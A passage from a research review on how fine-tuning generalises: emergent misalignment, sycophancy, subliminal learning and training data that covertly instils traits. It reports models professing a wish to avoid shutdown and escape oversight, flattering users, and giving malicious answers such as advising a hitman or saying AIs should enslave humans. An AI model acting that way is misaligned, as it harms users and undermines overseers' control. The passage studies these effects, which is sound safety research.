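| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varied commands fixed the problem with instructions but not the one with harder puzzles, where worked reasoning helped more. With both, SFT beat RL on nearly every test in the two tasks. The exception was a card game with five cards instead of four, where a Llama model scored 37% with RL and 23% with SFT.

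The comparison somewhat favors SFT. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model that they had trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct solutions, so the SFT models learned indirectly from RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. On Llama, it solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. But the jump from 0% to 89% needed neither RL nor worked reasoning, because a search program supplied the answers. That jump is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the failure.

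The fake test suggests that the failure Chu and colleagues call memorisation was a trained habit spreading too far, rather than a patch that did not reach far enough. Nothing in the training set had shown the model that the wording of the commands mattered, so it did not learn what the developers intended and kept answering "up" on new prompts where the instructions asked for something different.

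### Who wrote the training answers

Chu and colleagues' RL runs also trained under a single rule, so narrow prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Several groups point to where the answers come from. In SFT they usually come from another source, whereas RL is normally on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how much their scores fell on others, including mathematics and two safety tests. The clearest comparison is between two runs in which Qwen 2.5 7B learned an arithmetic puzzle about equally well. With SFT on a larger model's answers, it gained 10.4 points on the puzzle and lost an average of 29.2 points on the other tasks. With REINFORCE, a simple form of RL, it gained 11.9 points on the puzzle and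 lost none on the other tasks.

Chen and colleagues also removed other differences between RL and SFT one at a time. Dropping the KL penalty changed little, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each answer's reward with the average, forgot about as little as models trained with more elaborate algorithms that do. The most direct test kept SFT and changed only the data. The model still forgot a great deal when it imitated correct answers it had written before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when it imitated a fresh set written at the start of each pass through the data.

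This is surprising on the usual mathematical account. SFT minimises one form of the KL divergence between the model and an ideal target, and RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse form:

SFT: Σ P_target × ln( P_target / P_model)

RL: Σ P_model × ln( P_model / P_target)

The first sum heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an output the target produces. The second penalises this very little, because each term is multiplied by the model's own probability. One would therefore expect RL to cause more loss of old skills.

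Chen and colleagues show with a small simulation that the expectation depends on the shape of the model. They represented the old skill and the new task as two separate bell curves and trained a model to cover the new one. A model with a single bell curve had to leave the old skill to reach the new task, and RL forgot slightly more than SFT. Its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for SFT. When the model had two bell curves, RL moved the spare one onto the new task and left the other largely alone. SFT took probability from the old curve to cover the new one more quickly, and its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.12. A real language model can do many different things, so it is probably closer to the second case, but this simple simulation doesn't prove that it behaves the same way.

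*RL's Razor* (2025) similarly argues that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's. On-policy methods reached the same performance with less movement. SimPO, a relative of DPO, moved the model further when the model had not written the pairs of better and worse answers itself. Chen and colleagues agree about on-policy data but found that this distance did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

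Some newer methods try to give SFT the same advantage. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason more briefly. Training on freshly sampled answers shortened the reasoning while maintaining accuracy, but training on a fixed dataset shortened it only modestly and reduced accuracy substantially. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) imitates on-policy training one token at a time and reports better generalisation than ordinary SFT. For models that also take images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data, an approach closer to Lin and colleagues' remedy.

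Keeping old skills differs from applying a new one to new prompts, but the two are connected because following an unfamiliar instruction is itself an old skill. Chu and colleagues' SFT models seem to have lost that skill. Part of RL's advantage on new inputs may therefore come from changing less of the model's other behavior, and in that respect RL looks more local than SFT.

It also follows that the distinction between preference training and imitation doesn't quite explain which methods carry over better to new inputs. SFT on fresh answers from the model itself shares much of RL's advantage, while DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers probably lacks it. Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers rather than human preferences, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to RLHF.

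### What a theorem can promise

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that under certain conditions a model trained on n prompts comes close to the best possible one. They describe each answer by a list of features φ and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum, θ* · φ. The trained model multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(θ · φ) and rescales, which is the usual optimum for RLHF with a penalty weight of 1. Training has to find weights θ that do as well as θ*. Performance here means the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

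n^(−1/2)

Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore halves the bound on the shortfall, regardless of the number of features. The bound assumes that training reaches an optimum on the n prompts. The proof guarantees the same rate for ordinary gradient ascent after about n² steps, or about n⁴ if each step uses a single prompt.

The average is over the same population of prompts that the training sample came from, so the theorem mainly concerns new prompts from that population. Li and colleagues also need a condition they call feature coverage. The training prompts cover a direction if the possible answers to at least one of them differ along it. The features of every possible answer to every possible prompt must lie in covered directions, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

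The condition is needed because the gradient equals V(θ* − θ), where the matrix V measures how much the possible answers to the training prompts vary in each direction. If the answers don't vary in some direction, V is zero there, and training doesn't change the weight in that direction, however wrong it is.

Suppose an answer has two features, usefulness and harmfulness, with true weights of 2 and −3. If the possible answers to the training prompts differ in usefulness but never in harmfulness, training can learn the usefulness weight but leaves the harmfulness weight at 0. On a new prompt with two equally useful answers, one of which scores a point higher on harmfulness, the ideal model would multiply the odds of the less harmful answer by e³, or about 20, but the trained model leaves them unchanged. If the answers differed in harmfulness by only 0.01, the error in the odds would be about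 3%. The theorem's feature coverage condition limits it to small errors like this one.

So the theorem doesn't apply to prompts that differ from the training set in relevant ways, because its condition excludes them. A prompt that looks unusual could still meet the condition if the network represents it with features that training has already covered.

Li and colleagues also assume that the true reward is available, which removes the errors of a learned reward model. They check their results in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, not on language models. They warn that applying the guarantees to safety-critical uses without allowing for errors in these assumptions could lead people to underestimate the danger.

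### Attitudes that shift together

Better summaries and more solved puzzles are weak evidence about character. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to it, the opinions, traits and desires that a model professes. They had a language model write statements that a person with a given trait would agree or disagree with, such as "I dislike reading fictional stories" for a test of openness. They then asked other models whether they would say each statement. Across 133 such tests, human checkers found about 95% of the sampled agree-or-disagree labels correct. Each test had equal numbers of agree and disagree statements, so a model that said yes to everything would score 50%.

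The models had up to 52 billion parameters and up to 1,000 steps of RLHF. The training aimed at helpfulness rather than harmlessness, but it changed much else. The largest RLHF model agreed much more often than the pretrained one with statements expressing agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and much less often with narcissistic or psychopathic ones. It moved away from nihilism and towards virtue ethics, favoured both immigration and gun rights, leaned towards Buddhism, and claimed to be conscious. It also expressed a stronger desire to avoid being shut down and to have less human oversight.

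These shifts are hard to explain as fixes to particular answers, unless the training conversations covered religion, gun rights and shutdown. Some of them also fit a single character who is agreeable, conscientious and open to ideas. The stated wish for less oversight fits that character less well, and Perez and colleagues suggest that the political views may simply reflect those of the raters.

The attitudes could also have spread in more than one way. Perez and colleagues tested the reward models on the same statements and concluded that the reward models strongly shape the RLHF models' answers. A reward model that gave higher scores to certain opinions could have reinforced them directly in training conversations that touched on the subject. On subjects those conversations didn't cover, the language model must have generalized the change itself. The results do not distinguish between these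 two routes.

These results all come from models' answers to questions about themselves, and Perez and colleagues caution against taking such answers at face value. For example, a model whose answers express a desire to avoid shutdown may not act to prevent it.

Not every broad trait came from preference training. Perez and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion back to them. The largest models matched the user's view on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and about research on language processing. The rate was similar before RLHF and at every stage of it, and the reward models gave higher scores to sycophantic answers.

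## Does training on one narrow task change answers to unrelated questions?

Training a model on one subject and asking it about others is a cleaner test than the one Perez and colleagues ran. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) did this with computer code in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported this experiment, the original one on emergent misalignment, in 2025.

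### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw. The requests never mention security, and the replies contain only code, with no warning about the flaw. For instance, when a user asks for a function that copies a file, the assistant's code copies the file and then gives everyone on the computer permission to change it.

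The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. Researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly, and some of its answers were unexpectedly harmful. It told a user who had had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman, suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and said that AIs should enslave humans.

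GPT-4o also served as the judge. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. According to the article's supplement, the researchers dropped answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted the others as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a judge may mark gibberish as harmful. Without the coherence filter, a model that had only become less fluent could therefore look malicious.

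On eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. On a wider set of 48 questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The researchers had selected the eight questions, so 20% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The rate also depends on which answers count. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) excludes refusals, answers written in code and incoherent answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are code, 10 are refusals and 10 are incoherent. If 10 of the remaining 50 are malicious, the reported rate is 20%, but it would be 10% if all 100 answers counted.

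Betley and colleagues also found that the insecure-code models differed markedly from the control models on two standard benchmarks. One measures how often a model breaks ethical norms when making social decisions, and the other measures how often it repeats common human falsehoods.

### What the controls rule out

One control model was trained on the same 6,000 requests, but with secure code as the answers. It did not become misaligned in the same way, so neither fine-tuning in general nor training only on code explains the effect.

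Another control kept the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for vulnerabilities, for example for teaching. This model didn't show similar misalignment either, though later experiments have qualified that result. Since the code was the same in both cases, the difference must come from how it fit the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the training examples makes the difference, because giving someone flawed code is helpful if they asked for it but not if they don't know about the flaws.

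The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, while giving malicious answers to harmless questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. It gave misaligned answers to the eight questions, but a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong change. So both models largely kept the refusal habit that Millière calls shallow, and the misalignment appeared on prompts that the habit doesn't cover.

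The effect doesn't depend on undoing the developers' earlier post-training, because it also appears in a base model, which has had none. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After fine-tuning, it answered everything in code, so they placed the eight questions inside a small web application, raised the coherence cut-off to 95 and reviewed the misaligned answers manually. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, and at a much lower rate after training on secure code. The exact rates are less reliable than the overall finding, because a line of code that displays a sinister message can count both as insecure code and as misalignment.

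### Other subjects and other models

Insecure code is one of many kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

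Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley and colleagues. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wishing for more power didn't count. They also read samples of the high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned, and confirmed that most of those answers were misaligned.

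Wrong advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they produced the data and to the code models' tendency to answer in code, which doesn't count as misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. In sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure.

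The experiment was repeated with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the new training, this version scored 7% for misalignment because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas. Afterward, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training offered little protection, at least with supervised fine-tuning.

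Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training data contains very little harmful content. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then removed the instruction from the data. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often in the resulting 14,927 sequences. GPT-4o models trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers, mainly when the questions copied the format of the training prompts. Models trained on number sequences generated without the evil instruction showed almost no misalignment.

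Smaller open models also show the effect. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and 99% of their answers were coherent. The smallest affected model in those experiments had half a billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27%, 35% and 27% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, measured on 168 prompts from outside those fields.

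The widest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. For each dataset, they removed the test items on the same subject. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

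(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This is the share of the possible worsening that happened. A rise from 0% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% both give 0.2.

Averaged over the datasets and behaviours, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary capability tests also fell by almost seven points. Qwen's shift may be small because Domingues and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters, which in this model reached the attention layers in only a quarter of the network. The shifts were near zero for control models trained on good answers to the same prompts.

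It's unclear whether larger models are more susceptible. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini, 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, and they think the effect emerges with scale. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Comparisons between model families don't isolate the effect of size, because the families also differ in many other ways, including how each developer trained the model.

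### Rewarding bad answers instead of showing them

Nearly all of these results come from supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, so they show what imitation can do. Far fewer experiments use rewards or preferences, but those deserve extra weight because the patching view is about preference training.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning in four areas: insecure code and advice on health, law and car maintenance. A grader rewarded wrong answers in one set of runs and right answers in another. The models rewarded for wrong answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues tested the latest version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. For many of the areas, these versions were still significantly misaligned.

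This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the imitation experiments give. In those experiments the wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, and thousands of such answers might carry traces of a malicious author in their wording. Reinforcement learning supplies no such text, only scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because pretraining has already given the model a representation of it. (Whether that representation amounts to a persona is a separate question.)

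The helpful-only o3-mini became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one, unlike in the imitation experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when training is on-policy. That makes sense, because if a model almost never gives a certain kind of answer, the algorithm has almost no such answers to reward.

Other experiments with rewards have had mixed results. According to Puri and Prakash's *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), Jørgenvåg and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made open models more misaligned than imitation of the same number of samples, once a short round of imitation had started the process. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reinforcement learning taught models to cheat without making them egregiously misaligned.

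Puri and Prakash ran the most direct comparison of imitation (SFT) with preference training (DPO). They wrote 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions and 1,000 to financial ones, each pairing a sound answer with a harmful one. They then used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to favour the harmful answers. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. None of the DPO models' 800 answers was misaligned. If those answers were independent, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.4%.

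DPO had still changed the models. Puri and Prakash also measured how often a model gave the harmful answer in a new pair a higher probability than the sound one, after adjusting for length. For Llama, this share rose from 25% to 54–56% with SFT and to 67–71% with DPO. For Qwen, it rose from 23% to 46–47% with SFT, but only to 30–31% with DPO. The Llama figures are compatible with the zero in 800 because they compare only two answers, both of which may be improbable. Suppose the probability of the harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, while that of the sound answer falls from one in ten thousand to one in a million. The harmful answer is now the more probable of the two, but the model will still almost always write something else.

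Reward models changed much more. Before training, two open reward models never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs. After training on harmful pairs from one field, the Llama-based one preferred harmful answers in 86% to 97% of pairs from the seven other fields. For pairs of answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the figures were only 17% and 37%. A reward model trained on the same number of medical pairs to prefer more polite answers chose the harmful answer in 9.5% of the advice pairs, so the training procedure accounts for a little of the change.

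The attitudes in Perez and colleagues' study could have spread through the reward model, since a reward model can extend a preference from one subject to many others. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model against their altered reward models, so they haven't shown that the preference would carry over to the language model.

### How firm are the rates?

The measured rate of misalignment depends on how the answers are judged. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored a fixed set of answers using different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore reflect only differences in scoring. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-5.4 judge with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.6, which is high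 enough to detect large differences between groups of answers but too low to judge a single answer reliably.

Strange but harmless training data can also produce apparent misalignment. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% when they used crude toilet humour. Those rates fall within the range that Puri and Prakash found for supervised fine-tuning on harmful advice with models of about the same size. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that misalignment rates of a few per cent in small models may be due as much to unusual data as to harmful data.

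Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a related problem with human-written data. They trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. None of this accounts for misalignment rates of 20% to 50%, particularly when control models trained on good answers to the same prompts score close to zero.

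An average also hides large differences between questions. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a model's average harmlessness score was 73 out of 100 on some questions and 99 on others. Domingues and colleagues show that the choice of questions can hide the effect entirely. Across their eight open models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but discrimination still rose by 0.18 on their scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. Still, the eight questions tracked the average size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84.

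Low rates can still matter. If a model gives malicious answers to 6% of questions, and the answers are independent, a user who asks ten such questions has a 46% chance of receiving at least one malicious answer. However, most of the test questions invite opinions or advice, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### What remains of local patching?

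In these experiments, fine-tuning changed behaviour even on prompts that people would not call similar to the training prompts. A request for a file-copying function and a complaint about a husband have little in common except that both ask an assistant for help. The two controls that used the same kinds of coding task make it hard to attribute the result to general damage to the model.

A weaker version of the patching view still holds, because the similarity between a question and the training data affects the answer. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to format them as Python code. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers in this format. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, the code versions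 led to about half as much misalignment as the non-code versions.

Li, Dai and colleagues also measured similarity inside the network. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal response to each of 822 test prompts and calculated its distance from the average response to the training prompts. Prompts that were further from this average tended to get less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the model's internal state before fine-tuning, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation.

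This is roughly what we would expect from the linear model of fine-tuning, in which the change fades as the overlap between prompts shrinks. But prompts on subjects that people consider unrelated can evidently still overlap, so a developer can't tell from the topics alone where the change will stop.

The experiments provide much less evidence about training towards good answers. GPT-4o already scored 0% for misalignment on the eight questions, so training it on secure code could not have lowered its score. To see good behaviour spread on this test, researchers have to start with a model that behaves badly. OpenAI started with the insecure-code model, and training it on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score back to 0%. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery in their own model, but then noticed that the good answers in their training data were much longer than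 the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent speed disappeared.

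## Which other traits spread, and how far?

Researchers have seen traits much milder than malice spread, including flattery, made-up facts, a love of owls and a habit of mentioning goblins. How far these traits spread varies a great deal. Malice might spread for reasons that don't apply to them, because developers train models specifically against it and fiction is full of villains with many vices.

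### Flattery and fabrication

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to play a flatterer, a fabricator or a villain. For training data, they had GPT-5 answer questions in character, using 6,000 questions each on health, careers and car maintenance that Wang and colleagues had collected. When a user asks about an ankle that hurts after cold showers, the flatterer praises the user's wisdom, and the fabricator diagnoses "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and recommends enchanted copper anklets. Each model learned one character from one field and then answered questions from the other fields.

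GPT-4.1-mini judged how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Su and colleagues averaged over all the scores s that the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities p(s):

trait score = Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

A judge that gives a 60% probability to 80 and a 40% probability to 90 therefore produces a score of 84.

All three characters spread to the other fields in both models. Scores for flattery and fabrication in those fields were substantially higher than scores for villainy. The three scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that villainy spreads unusually easily.

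This is a smaller leap than the one from insecure code to hiring a hitman, because every training answer displays the character openly. A model that gushes about a user's ankle and then about their brakes may only have kept the same tone. Training on plain wrong advice, which has no such tone, made neither model noticeably malicious, although it misaligned GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Lost ability doesn't explain the villain's answers, since training on them barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

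### Weird generalisation

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes training data in which the trait is much harder to see. A model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds behaves as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Another model takes on a Hitler persona after fine-tuning on 90 harmless biographical answers that all fit Adolf Hitler. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists the Hitler dataset among those that cause broad misalignment.

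Harmless answers can do this because together they narrow down who the person is much more than each does alone. If each answer fitted half of all people, independently of the others, twenty answers would together fit only about one person in a million. The linear model of fine-tuning suggests why training might then change one general feature instead of 90 separate ones. With 90 topics and a shared feature as strong as each topic-specific one, training would shift the model's answer on a new topic about 99% as far as its answers on the trained topics. This assumes that the model already has some internal feature common to the answers Hitler would give, which seems likely for someone so widely written about.

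Betley, Cocola and colleagues made their datasets by hand, so they might have found only a few rare cases. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if it were the nineteenth century. In one of their four methods, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, and a program generates each dataset and fine-tunes a small model on it. The method then keeps the highest-scoring descriptions and alters them slightly to make new ones. Descriptions score higher if their data brings out the chosen behaviour, reads like ordinary training data and gives no hint of its effect.

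The four methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets of about 150 examples each. After a stronger judge rescored the answers, 6,575 still raised the chosen behaviour above its normal rate. One of these datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

Ye and colleagues had searched with a single model, Qwen3-1.7B, and then fine-tuned five others on every dataset. The effect carried over to all five for 72% of the datasets. The figure was 85% for the nineteenth-century datasets and 55% for those that encourage drunk driving. The effects that were hardest to predict carried over least often. When none of three AI auditors could pick the effect from a list, 53% of the datasets had the effect on all five models, compared with 84% when the auditors were right.

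People are poor at predicting these effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read sample datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They named a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have succeeded in 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same datasets, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused.

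The size of the collection shows that such datasets are plentiful if someone searches for them, but not how often ordinary training data has such effects. Many of the effects are also modest, and some disappear when Ye and colleagues repeat the training. Still, such datasets can also end up in training without anyone searching for them. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to have made the model more dishonest.

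### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it continue short sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on those numbers. The student often begins to name owls when asked about animals, and it mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

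Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the effect in 2025, explained it with a theorem about a teacher and a student that share a starting point. Suppose that a small change δ to the parameters gave the teacher its love of owls. On any prompt x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

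η × J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap of this step with δ is η × |J(x)δ|², which is never negative. So whatever the prompt is about, imitating the teacher moves the student's parameters in the direction that made the teacher love owls, or at worst at right angles to it.

A small example with made-up numbers shows why the shared start matters. A model has two weights, one for numbers and one for owls, and a number prompt has the features (1, 0.5) because the model doesn't keep the two subjects fully apart. Raising the teacher's owl weight by 1 raises its score on the number prompt by 0.5. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains until it matches this score changes its weights by (0.4, 0.2), so its owl weight rises by a fifth as much as the teacher's.

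Suppose that an unrelated student mixes the two subjects the other way round, so that the same prompt has the features (1, −0.5). Training it to raise its score by 0.5 changes its weights by (0.4, −0.2), which reduces its preference for owls. Some accidental overlaps like this strengthen the trait and others weaken it, so across many of them an unrelated student should acquire little of it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how closely related the teacher and student must be for a trait to spread. They used small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions with different random starting weights and pretraining data. They trained each teacher to prefer an animal, then trained students on number sequences the teacher wrote. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table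 gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
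| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |

A related starting model therefore makes the effect much more reliable and usually much stronger, but it isn't necessary. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order, the largest rise was still 61 points. Models can also be related through their pretraining data, and in OLMo sharing that data helped slightly more than sharing starting weights.

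Some of what passes between unrelated models may be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred about as often as in the teacher's completions but had no other pattern. Between copies of the same model, these random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Any student can copy a preference for certain numbers, but it is less clear why that preference would lead a student to like elephants.

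The advantage of a shared start disappeared when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train one model from another. The text still contained no animals, but the teacher gave its favourite animal a slightly higher probability of being the next word. A developer who only filters the text would miss this. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison, the effect fell sharply.

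Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tried the usual method on four models and found a meaningful effect in only one. It also failed to transmit a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. It reports that the effect disappears when researchers train the whole network. That explanation is too strong, because Tang and colleagues found the effect after training a whole network, although their evidence comes from a very small model.

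A student model may also acquire more than one trait at once. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured 30 traits and found that related traits tend to transfer together, in clusters that recur across models.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

All of these experiments use some form of imitation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that spread from a reward instead, in a deployed product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt described as a playful and wise AI mentor.

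The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks from its reinforcement learning runs. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

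That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it, and by nearly the same proportion. The same proportional increase can mean very different amounts. If mentions rose from 10 to 50 per thousand responses with the prompt and from 0.2 to 1 without it, both would have risen fivefold, but the habit would still be mostly confined to responses with the prompt.

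Supervised fine-tuning may also have spread the habit, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training data. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. It was already in training when the company removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, so the company told the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to avoid mentioning such creatures.

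This was not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the recycled answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to one by fine-tuning small models to mention goblins under a single system prompt and testing them under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly contained with some other prompts. They also trained three other behaviours, with 15 prompts for each. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before training, the less the behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

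### Predicting how far a trait will spread

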